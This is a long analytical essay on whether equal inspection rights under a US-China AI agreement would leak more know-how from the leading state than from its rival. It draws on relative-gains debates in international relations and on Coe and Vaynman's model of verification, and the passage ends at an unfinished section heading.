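# Does equal inspection of AI projects reveal more about the leader than about its rivals?

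## The objection and who makes it

Equal inspection gives rival states the same right to visit each other's sites, read each other's records or test each other's hardware to check an agreement. For artificial intelligence (AI), it could mean that American inspectors visit China's largest AI data centers, where many thousands of specialized chips train and run models, while Chinese inspectors visit America's. The two countries are the natural pair because together they hold 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). *If you can't trust then verify* describes a precedent in which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

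Some realists, who see states above all as competitors for power and security, object that equal inspection rights would favor rivals over the leader, the state with the most capable AI projects. The leader has more know-how to expose than a follower trying to catch up. The follower would therefore learn more from the same kind of visit, and the agreement would shrink the leader's lead.

### What inspectors would see

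How much a visit exposes depends first on what the agreement limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the number of arithmetic operations used in an AI training run and check compliance by tracking AI chips. A deal could also limit the speed of progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, called for slower gains in what models can do in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a milder agreement with no cap. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other monitor it, so that both have warning of large runs.

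In the simplest inspections, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. But a chip count does not show what the chips are doing. To find out whether a training run stayed below the threshold, Daley writes, a monitor might also want to know how the chips connect to one another, how busy they are, what traffic crosses the network, and what the training workload contains. Each request brings the inspector closer to information the host would rather keep secret.

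In this debate, know-how means whatever would let a rival build better AI, and inspection exposes some kinds much more than others. The most direct kind is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has, in effect, the finished model. But weights are kept in storage and chip memory, where an inspector walking the aisles cannot read them. Algorithms, data methods and training recipes (which data to use, in what order, with what settings) are recorded in code and logs, so an inspector who asks to examine the workload comes very close to seeing them. Cluster engineering, the skill of keeping thousands of chips working on one job, is partly visible in the cabling, cooling and rack layout.

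The instruments inspectors use could also reveal secrets. An article in War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, describes an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small AI model from only the power consumption of the hardware running it, and mentions stronger attacks that use electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration. This example does not show how much a power meter would reveal about a frontier model. But a power meter is an obvious tool for checking how hard a cluster is working, so how much an inspection reveals depends on what inspectors bring in or leave behind as well as what they look at.

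Anything inspectors learn beyond whether the host is keeping the rule is collateral information. In general, the access that shows a state is complying may also reveal secrets that a rival can use against it. Daley takes this idea, called the transparency-security trade-off, from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

### The argument in full

Written out, the objection has four premises:

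1. Equal access shows each side what the other has.
2. The leader has more that its rival lacks.
3. What inspectors see, their government can copy.
4. The leader cares about the gap between the two sides, and not only about how well it is doing itself.

Therefore the leader should refuse equal inspection.

Any of these assumptions can fail. If inspectors only count each side's chips, they may not learn anything about how to train a model. A state can be ahead overall and still lack a technique that its rival has had to invent. Model weights are easy to copy, but a cluster is much harder, because a good cooling layout helps only a government that has the chips to cool. International relations theorists have also long disagreed about whether states care about the gap between a rival's gains and their own.

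The conclusion does not quite follow even if all four premises are true. They establish that inspection harms the leader, and harms it more than the follower. Refusal makes sense only if that harm exceeds what the leader gains from the agreement, including what its own inspectors learn about the follower. Know-how also spreads through publications, hiring and theft, and the lead may be short. Mahmood, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, put China about seven months behind by general estimate. The harm from inspection should therefore include only what the follower learns from inspectors and would not soon have learned some other way.

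### Slowdown and cheating

People who oppose AI agreements often make this argument together with two others, and it is easy to lose track of which one their case depends on. One is that any slowdown favors the follower, who can catch up while the leader stands still. The other is that the follower will sign and then cheat.

The leak and the slowdown can occur separately. If inspectors could report only "complied" or "violated", the leak would be gone, but a slowdown would favor the follower exactly as much as before. Daley's agreement caps nothing and slows nobody down, but foreign inspectors still look into the leader's data centers, so the leak remains. Cheating and the leak are harder to address together, because the natural answer to a fear of cheating is more access, which makes the leak worse. A government can reasonably hold both fears, but it cannot relieve both by changing the amount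 of inspection.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) base their case mainly on slowdown and cheating. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They give two reasons why China favors AI arms control, neither of which involves inspectors learning anything. They write that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that courts and law will hold American firms to the rules while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese firms ignore them. They also write that China knows it is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products are built) and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

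Two other passages in the article come closer to the leak argument. In their history of arms control, Dodge and Hochberg write that an unscrupulous party learned more about the regulated weapons than a compliant one did. This seems to mean that the violator kept working with the weapons while the compliant side stopped, which is again a point about cheating. The other passage is a warning that the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has proposed, could work well for a "fast-follower" by imposing "technological diffusion and regulatory delay on the leader". Such diffusion is close to the leak at issue, but it would happen through an international organization rather than an inspection team. Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this middle section, with their editing, from ideas that arose in a conversation between Claude and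 one of them.

The same section also contains the claim that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected at all, which fits poorly with the leak argument. Both could be true, because inspectors might fail to establish compliance and still learn secrets. But the less inspectors can observe, the less they can leak, so a critic who says they can observe almost nothing has a much weaker case that inspection reveals too much.

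*AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 by the Washington think tank R Street, makes a similar argument. It favors talks but opposes signing any agreement. Its historical cases are Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built without limits, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the convention against such weapons. It adds that if the United States limits its own firms, other countries can catch up. None of its arguments depends on what inspectors might see.

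### Who makes the leak argument

Daley comes closest to making the argument directly. Daley writes that a monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a state can bring computing power to bear, what holds it back, which sites do secret government work, and how a leading laboratory runs "its most valuable industrial process". Only the last is plainly know-how that would help a rival catch up. The others are weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a crisis, and a follower has those too. Daley does say that a leader may refuse monitoring that a laggard would welcome, but for a different reason. Daley's reason is that if a large lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, warning the rival weakens that advantage, even if the rival copies nothing.

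Daley also gives reasons why the leak may be harder to contain than the four premises suggest. Suppose the inspected state hands over only attestations, which are signed statements from its hardware about what it ran. A long series of them may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when analysts combine it with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data its rival has stored. So it restricts what it provides, the rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows again. This is an argument about incentives, not a finding. Daley does not conclude that leaders should refuse inspection, but calls for channels through which the inspected party can verify what the other side collected and kept. Daley concedes that whether such channels would hold against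 a hostile state is still conjecture.

Researchers who are open to cooperation also acknowledge the problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors certifying the amount of computing power in a data center could learn details of its hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems, but adds that the parties can often avoid this by restricting what they verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that verification has historically had to avoid leaks that endanger security and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. A frontier model's training recipe is arguably both security-sensitive and a trade secret. For similar reasons, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets.

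No official or company appears to have made the whole argument in public, but some have supported some of its premises. Mahmood told the House committee that the American trade secrets, capabilities and hardware that China steals feed its economy and military, which is a reason to care about the gap. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called China's incentives to steal American AI mixed, in part because a copied model may contain hidden triggers or deliberate poison. But Lohn had no doubt that China is actively acquiring expertise, hardware and models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, stressed the importance of the American lead and named access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic was arguing for tighter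 controls on chips, so this emphasis is unsurprising. If it is right, it weakens the objection somewhat, because inspections would not give China chips.

### The same fear in Beijing

Outsiders' accounts of Chinese thinking suggest that China does not want equal inspection, though it should if such inspection favors the follower. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The magazine adds that the "unequal treaties" China signed in the 19th century left its officials wary of deals that might slow the country down or keep it in the second tier. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects Beijing to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that would keep it permanently in second place.

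The Economist also reports a Chinese version of the leak argument. Some people in China suspect that exchanges of safety data are a ruse to take the country's technical secrets. The magazine does not name them, so it is hard to tell how widespread the suspicion is or whether the people who would negotiate share it. But the suspicion is not absurd. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, notes in the same article that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to tell apart from information that matters for developing AI. To get around this, the article says, the two countries could agree on tests and keep the results to themselves.

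Washington and Beijing cannot both be right that inspection would shift the balance against them, because the gap cannot both narrow and widen. But they may fear losing different things. The leader has training recipes to protect, while the follower may care more about hiding a bottleneck, a military site, or how far behind it is. States have refused inspectors before for reasons other than a technological lead, as the Soviet Union did when its objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. If each government assumes the worst about what the other would learn, both could refuse an exchange that would have left the gap about the same.

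### US-China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments now talk about AI regularly but have not announced any inspections. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the agreement. The Straits Times reported that Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military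 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese entities rent in overseas data centers. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

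## What relative-gains theory says about an unequal leak

The objection to equal inspection assumes that states care about the gap with a rival. International relations scholars argued over whether they do through much of the 1980s and 1990s. They distinguish a state's absolute gain, how much better off a deal makes it, from its relative gain, what it gets compared with its rival. Two countries might both get richer by opening their markets to each other, but one may still refuse because the other would get richer faster and spend the difference on warships.

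### Why realists ask who gains more

Realists start from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce promises or stop attacks. Each state has to look after its own safety, which depends on how strong it is compared with the others. In 1979 Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the period, argued that two states may turn down a deal that would bring large gains to both, because each fears how the other will use its new strength (quoted in an Open University course text). A state may fear this even from a friendly partner, because a hostile government may later replace the friendly one and inherit whatever strength the deal brought.

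In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco used this idea to criticize the neoliberal institutionalists, who accept that anarchy makes cooperation hard but think international institutions can help states cooperate despite it. He argued that they had misunderstood the realist view of anarchy. Institutionalists worried mostly about cheating, which institutions can help to detect. Realists also worry that a partner will keep every promise and still gain more than they do. The leak from inspection is a good example, because an inspector who obeys every rule still learns from what they see.

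Grieco wrote the idea as a formula for the value a state places on a deal:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for the gap between the two gains. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. If k were zero, U would equal V, and the state would consider only its own gain. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies. He expected it to be higher between long-standing adversaries, on matters of security, and wherever a partner can easily convert its gains into power.

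*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) applies the formula to a deal that brings one state 25 units of some good (V) and its partner 60 (W). With k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5 to the first state, which is just above zero, so the state accepts. With k at 1 the deal is worth −10, and with k at 2, −45. The state receives 25 units in every case, but a profitable deal becomes a loss once k exceeds V/(W − V), which is about 0.71 here.

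Under the formula, a leader can also value an agreement that leaves it worse off. Suppose the leader loses 5 units from a deal and the follower loses 20. With k at 1, the leader values the deal at −5 + 15 = 10. A leader that cares a great deal about the gap should therefore welcome some agreements that harm it, so long as they harm its rival more. Concern for relative gains is a reason to refuse deals that narrow the lead overall, and inspection is only one part of a deal.

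Lieshout accepts the basic assumptions of realism but thinks Grieco draws too gloomy a conclusion from them. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it expects its partners to gain more. His formula is much more permissive. If the state gains 25 and its partner 26, the state would refuse only if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, exceeded 25. Under the formula, a state could therefore accept inspection that leaks slightly more about it than about its rivals, if the agreement is worth enough, whereas under the verbal rule it would refuse.

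Lieshout also complains that Grieco leaves out the status quo. A state should compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses, and refusal may be worse than an unequal bargain. Lieshout's example is a state that dislikes how much its ally will gain from an alliance but joins anyway, because otherwise a common enemy will destroy it. By the same reasoning, a state should refuse a deal that favors it over its partner if it would do better with no deal. For a leader in AI, refusing inspection means living with whatever dangers the agreement was supposed to reduce, while know-how keeps spreading by other routes.

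### When a gap becomes dangerous

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that realists and institutionalists had each started from an assumption that made their conclusion likely. Realists assumed that states want relative gains, and institutionalists assumed that they want absolute gains. Powell built a simple game in which the states' preferences stay the same and their circumstances change. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), by a political scientist, explains this approach by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, so they can explain its different behavior in the two markets without assuming that its goal has changed.

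Powell argues that a state's concern with relative gains depends on the cost of using force. If a rival can turn its relative gain into a successful attack at an acceptable cost, a state that falls behind may later lose everything, so it has to care about the gap. If force costs too much, the rival cannot do much with its advantage, and the state can accept a deal that gives the rival more.

Some invented numbers show how this works, though Powell's own model is different. Suppose a rival holds 40% of a disputed territory and has a 40% chance of winning all of it in a war, but its losses from fighting would equal 20% of the territory in value. Attacking is worth 40 − 20 = 20, which is less than the 40 it already has. If a deal raises its chance of winning to 45%, attacking is worth 25, so the rival still doesn't attack. But if its losses from fighting were only 3, the same deal would make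 attacking worth 42, and the rival would go to war.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* connects this to the prisoner's dilemma, which both camps liked to use. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the post's version, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. Over three rounds, those losses add up to 3 and 15, which seems a strong argument for patience, but only if both players survive all three rounds. If one can eliminate the other after the first, they are playing a different game. The post also draws on a later article by Powell, from 1994, to argue that the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are, so Grieco's k has to be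 explained and cannot simply be assumed.

### How many rivals there are

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and concluded that this makes cooperation harder between two states. With more than two, the effect weakens, because a state that gives its partner the larger share of a deal may still gain relative to every state outside it.

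Lieshout's deal can illustrate this if the formula is adapted so that a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. Only the two parties to the deal gain anything, and k is 1. With two states in the world, the deal is worth −10 to the state that gets 25, as before. With three, the others gain 30 on average, and the deal is worth 25 − 5 = 20. With eleven, the others gain 6 on average, and the deal is worth 44. However, this arithmetic treats every other state as an equal threat. A government that fears one rival and hardly thinks about the other nine will compare itself with that rival alone, and the deal will again be worth −10 to it.

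Snidal added that seeking relative gains makes much less difference if the states would not be in a prisoner's dilemma when counting only absolute gains. He concluded that relative gains could not support the general realist case against cooperation, though they might affect which states cooperate with each other when a few states dominate.

Grieco answered both critics in a 1993 exchange in the American Political Science Review. He and Powell disagreed about whether to treat concern for relative gains as part of what states want or as a result of the constraints they face. Powell responded by discussing what each kind of assumption is good for. Grieco also questioned the assumptions behind Snidal's result about the number of states, and Snidal offered an additional proof meant to show that the result did not depend on them. Both critics presented their work as building on realism as well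 as on its liberal rival.

The exchange did not settle how small a gap a state can safely ignore. Grieco wrote elsewhere that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities" (also quoted in the Open University text). A realist can defend the word "any" by pointing out that nobody knows what a war will cost in ten years, or what the rival will have built by then, so a cautious government protects its margin even when force looks far too costly to use. This is a fair reply to Powell, but a government that applied it strictly could hardly trade with a rival or let its scientists publish.

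### Which conditions an AI race meets

The race between the United States and China meets Snidal's condition for relative gains to matter. Each country regards the other as its main competitor, so the existence of other states does little to reduce its concern about relative gains. The race also has most of the features that Grieco expected to raise k. The two countries are long-standing adversaries, both treat AI as a security matter, and companies and armed forces use the same models.

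The race is a prisoner's dilemma if each government would most like to press ahead while the other holds back. But if both believe that an unchecked race could end in disaster for everybody, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and relative gains should then count for less. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, for the sake of American leadership. This suggests that Washington is nearer the first position, although one remark is thin evidence of how a government would act in a negotiation.

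Powell's condition is the hardest to judge. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which would make a major war very damaging to both sides, and a few weeks' progress in AI would not obviously change that. The follower could therefore learn something from inspection and still be unable to turn it into force. However, a better model might make some kinds of force easier to use, such as a cyberattack that disables a power grid without an invasion. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a small gap into a large one, which is when Daley expects a leader to guard its advantage most closely. So the same leak could be trivial or serious. To judge which, realists and their critics would both need to know how quickly a lead in models becomes a military advantage, and nobody has measured that.

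Lieshout adds that differences in strength make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs. A leader that is far ahead can let its rival gain a little without much danger. If that is right, the state with the most to expose may also be in the least danger from exposing it, which reverses part of the realist objection. This is less reassuring if the lead is as short as Mahmood estimated.

Some of what the two countries could gain is inherently relative. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* borrows the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's argument that when two states divide something they both want, more for one means less for the other. The post's example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India gave up part of what it wanted, and the goodwill that followed was a further benefit that left the division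 unchanged. A lead in AI is also relative, because a month gained by the follower is a month lost by the leader, but avoiding an accident makes both countries safer. The leader has to weigh the lead it would lose against its share of the safety benefit, so it needs some idea of how large the loss would be.

### An invented example in months

Suppose the leader has know-how that would save the follower 6 months if the follower learned all of it, and the follower has know-how that would save the leader 1 month. The leader also has more computing power, which adds 3 months to its lead. The lead is then 6 − 1 + 3 = 8 months. These numbers are made up to make the argument easier to check.

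Suppose inspection leaks the same share, s, of each side's know-how. The follower gains 6s months and the leader gains s months, so the lead falls by 5s months.

| Share leaked | Follower gains (months) | Leader gains (months) | Fall in lead (months) | Lead afterwards (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

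The follower gains six times as much as the leader in every row, so the realists are right that the leak is unequal, and reducing inspectors' access doesn't make it equal. But reducing access does shrink the leader's loss, from a month and a half of its lead if inspectors learn 30% of what there is to know to about three days if they learn 2%. Even if they learned everything, the leader would keep the three months of its lead that come from computing power.

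Inspection also accounts for only part of the fall in the lead. Suppose half of what leaks in the 30% case would soon have leaked anyway, in both directions. The lead would then have shrunk from 8 months to 7.25 without inspection, compared with 6.5 with it. The added leak therefore shortens the lead by 0.75 months, half of the fall shown in the table.

Grieco's formula can then show how large a benefit the leader needs to offset the leak. Assume for simplicity that the agreement brings both countries the same benefit in safety or warning, B, which the leader can measure in months of lead. With a 30% leak, and ignoring what each country would have learned anyway, the leader values the deal at B + 0.3 − 1.5k. If k is 4, meaning the leader cares a great deal about relative gains, it will sign only if B is worth more than 5.7 months. With a 2% leak, the same leader needs a benefit worth only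 0.38 months. So a government can care intensely about relative gains and still accept inspection, provided that inspectors see little. Coe and Vaynman's model addresses how little inspectors can see while still catching violations.

### Do both sides leak the same share?

Equal access rights need not expose equal shares of know-how. If inspectors learn 30% of the leader's know-how and only 10% of the follower's, perhaps because the follower is better at hiding things, the lead falls by 1.7 months instead of 1.5. If they learn 2% of the leader's and 12% of the follower's, each side gains 0.12 months and the lead does not change. The follower would have to be six times as exposed as the leader to keep the lead constant, which seems unlikely if every kind of know-how is equally easy to see.

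The effect of equal inspection on the lead depends on whether the leader's advantage is in the things that inspectors look at. Suppose 5 of the leader's 6 months are in training recipes and the other 1 is in cluster engineering, while the follower's 1 month is all in cluster engineering, because it has had to get more out of weaker chips. Inspectors who walk through the data centers but read no code might learn 20% of the cluster engineering and none of the recipes. Each side then gains 0.2 months, and the lead stays at 8 months. If inspectors could also read training logs on both sides, they could learn a great deal about the recipes, and the leader would lose far more than the follower.

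### Can the follower use what it sees?

The table's figures also hold only if a country can use everything its inspectors learn. The inspectors may not understand what they see, and their government still has to get what they learn to the engineers who train models. If the follower could use only a third of what it learned in the 30% case, it would gain 0.6 months instead of 1.8. The lead would fall by 0.3 months if the leader used everything it learned, and by 0.5 months if the leader also used only a third. Some techniques help only on clusters that the follower cannot yet build, so the 6 months and the 3 months are not really separate quantities.

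There are also reasons to adjust in the other direction. A follower may benefit from learning what a rival is doing, even if it doesn't learn how to do it. If it finds out that the rival has committed a huge cluster to one approach, it can stop spending money on the alternatives. The two governments may also differ in how freely they pass secrets to companies. In the 30% case, if the follower's government passed on everything and the leader's passed on nothing, the lead would fall by 1.8 months. This is only 0.3 months more than in the table, because the leader had little to learn.

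If inspection has a 1% chance of exposing all the know-how on both sides, the leader loses only 0.05 months on average. But no government would judge the risk by that average if the bad outcome meant losing 5 months at once. The obvious worry is a leak of model weights.

Repeated inspections may be the realists' best argument against accepting a small leak. Suppose inspectors visit every month and each time learn 2% of the know-how that is still secret. After twelve visits they have learned about 21.5% of the original secret know-how, and the lead has fallen by roughly 1.1 months, compared with 0.1 after one visit. If they look at the same racks each time and learn nothing new after the first visit, the total loss stays at 0.1 months.

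## A model of how much inspection a deal can bear

Inspectors who see very little do the leader little harm, but they may miss a violation. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a game-theoretic model of this problem. Two rivals could save the money they spend on weapons by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would lead to, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect. Their model is meant to explain why states so often refuse to do that.

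### The players and their choices

The basic version has two states with a dispute to settle. The prover could arm in secret and has to show that it has not, and the verifier checks. For AI, arming might mean carrying out a training run above an agreed limit. Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The verifier either offers a way to divide whatever the two states are disputing, or gives up on bargaining and takes a costly action against the prover. This could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent, because each is an expensive way for the verifier to protect its power.
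2. The prover opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If the prover accepts, it decides whether to invest in secret arming, which costs something and may fail.
4. Before the next round, the verifier may detect the investment. It is more likely to do so if the prover is open. The verifier sometimes misses a violation but never sees one that isn't there.

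Openness also changes what each state can expect if bargaining breaks down. Inspectors may discover the prover's weaknesses, so in a conflict, the prover's openness never helps the prover or hurts the verifier. This is how the model represents the transparency-security trade-off. The model counts an arms race as a conflict, so it can cover a follower that copies the leader's training methods and races ahead with them, as well as one that attacks a data center.

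Without a deal, the prover arms and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman point out in an online appendix that it stays closed because openness would only give the verifier an advantage, and not to hide the arming, which the verifier expects anyway. By the same logic, a leader that keeps inspectors out of its data centers may have no violation to hide.

### The floor on access

The prover will keep a deal only if cheating is a bad bet. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the condition is:

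[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the verifier detects an attempt that fails, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the prover would be if it armed successfully than if the verifier caught and punished it. S is the combined cost of arming and conflict that the deal spares the two states. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating, and the left-hand side is the expected loss. The verifier withdraws the rewards of the deal if the prover succeeds in arming, which soon becomes obvious, or if the prover fails and the verifier notices.

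Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to cheat costs 0.6 and has a 10% chance of success, that success would gain the prover 70, and that the deal saves 10. The expected profit from cheating is 0.1 × 70 − 0.6 = 6.4. If the verifier detects 60% of failed attempts, the prover loses the benefits of the deal with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, for an expected loss of 6.4. This loss equals the profit, so 60% is the lowest detection rate that supports a deal. If the deal saved 16, detecting a third of failed attempts would be enough. States therefore need less inspection when they gain more from the agreement.

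Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already provide enough detection, the two states can agree without inspections; otherwise, the prover has to let the verifier inspect. The requirement depends on what the agreement limits. They note that holding a technically advanced state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few secret weapons would change the balance of power less under the higher limit. Similarly, a cap that leaves both countries with capable AI models should need less inspection than a ban on training new ones.

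### The ceiling on access

Suppose first that inspectors learn nothing useful beyond whether the prover is complying. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a prover that cheated would gain no head start, because the verifier would know at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal. The verifier therefore risks nothing by signing, and both states save the cost of an arms race for as long as the deal holds. Monitoring need not be perfect, because the prover also benefits from the deal and wants to keep it.

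This result weakens the argument that a leader should refuse a deal because the follower will cheat. In the model, the fear of cheating prevents a deal only if catching a cheat requires inspections that expose too much. But the proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain. If inspectors could not find a small secret AI project however much access they had, a ban on such projects might fail even if inspections leaked nothing.

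When inspections do expose useful secrets, more openness gives the verifier more reason to break the deal and exploit what it knows. Beyond some level of openness, the verifier would rather do that than comply. The prover foresees this and refuses to open that far. Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling on access the security requirement. In their model, access reaches the ceiling when the verifier's payoff from exploiting an open prover and the prover's payoff from shutting the inspectors out and arming add up to everything the states have to divide.

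If any inspection thorough enough to reassure the verifier would expose the prover too much, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors, in arms talks between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

The ceiling reflects only the worry that a leak will make breaking the deal too attractive, whereas a realist leader may object to any leak that shrinks its lead. In the model, a follower could learn a little from inspections without preventing a deal, as long as it would still rather keep the agreement.

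### When both sides inspect

In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to agreements in which each side inspects the other. Either state can now arm, and each chooses how open to be. A deal exists if and only if the trade-off is mild enough for both. A leader with too much to expose can therefore block an agreement that the follower would sign, much as the realists expect.

For example, suppose the follower needs a 0.6 chance of catching the leader in a violation, but the leader's ceiling is 0.5. There is no deal, because inspections that catch more than half of violations would reveal too much about how the leader trains its models. Suppose the inspectors then switch to a method that catches violations just as well but reveals less about the training. If this raises the leader's ceiling to 0.8, any level of detection from 0.6 to 0.8 would allow a deal, provided the follower can also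 tolerate its own exposure. The follower may still learn more than the leader, but the inequality no longer prevents a deal. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party or better remote sensing could also ease the trade-off.

This example gives each country a separate floor and ceiling, which simplifies the single joint condition in the appendix. There, each side has a best alternative to keeping the deal, such as cheating in secret, walking away or exploiting what it has seen. The condition is that the two alternatives together are worth no more than the total the deal has to divide.

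Suppose that total is 100, the leader's best alternative is worth 55 and the follower's is worth 40. A deal is possible because the alternatives add up to only 95. If opening the leader's data centers raises the follower's alternative to 44, the sum is 99 and a deal is still possible, but the follower now has to receive at least 44. If its alternative rises to 50, the sum is 105 and no division can satisfy both. So even when exposure does not rule out a deal, the leader may have to accept worse terms. Between the United States and China, those terms could include anything they bargain over, from tariffs to export controls.

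The condition doesn't require the two sides to be equally open. Suppose the leader can accept any level of detection from 0.6 to 0.8, while the follower's range is 0.85 to 0.95, perhaps because it is more tempted to cheat and so needs closer watching. No single level suits both, but a deal is possible with the leader at 0.7 and the follower at 0.9. If the two governments insisted on equal detection, they would lose an agreement that both prefer to none.

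Equal inspection rights may also give unequal chances of detection. Coe and Vaynman expect a more open society to be easier to monitor from outside. With the same number of inspectors, the same powers, and what each side learns from newspapers, satellites and company reports, the two sides might detect 90% of violations in the United States and 70% in China. China would then have to admit more inspectors than the United States does to make detection equally likely. But the model has no term for national pride, and a government that still resents the unequal treaties of the 19th century might refuse terms that looked similarly unequal.

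### Know-how cannot be recalled

In the model, each side's expected outcome from a conflict depends on who is open to inspection at the time, so a prover that shuts the inspectors out recovers its earlier position. This is a reasonable simplification for some military secrets, because a state can move its missiles or change its guards' routines once the inspectors have gone. It fits know-how badly, because engineers who have learned a rival's training recipe still know it after the inspections stop.

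Such leaks are especially hard to control when the inspectors are human. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), the two sides can agree on where a camera points and how sharp its pictures are. The host can decide where an inspector goes and even confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot check what the inspector remembers. Secrets may also leak before the first inspection. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that developing verification hardware together could require rivals to have deep knowledge of each other's existing chips.

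In the earlier example, the leader gets 55 and the follower gets 40 without a deal, and a deal saves 5, leaving 100 to divide. Suppose that inspections permanently give the follower know-how that shifts 6 from the leader to the follower. The leader can't undo this leak by closing its data centers, so the follower has more than a brief chance to exploit it. The follower can now get 46 on its own and will insist on at least that much to stay in the deal. This leaves the leader at most 54, less than the 55 it would have had without inspections, so it should refuse. If the leak shifted only 3, up to 57 would remain for the leader, and the deal could still be worth signing.

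Coe and Vaynman do not analyze permanent leaks, but this arithmetic strengthens the realist objection. If the leader tries inspections for a year and then withdraws, its rivals keep what they learned. A follower might also sign mainly to inspect the leader's project, and leave once it has learned enough.

The damage may not last, because a recipe that the follower copies this year may be worth little once the leader has moved on to a better one. But an agreement that slows the leader's progress would also keep its old recipes valuable for longer.

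### How high are the floor and ceiling for AI?

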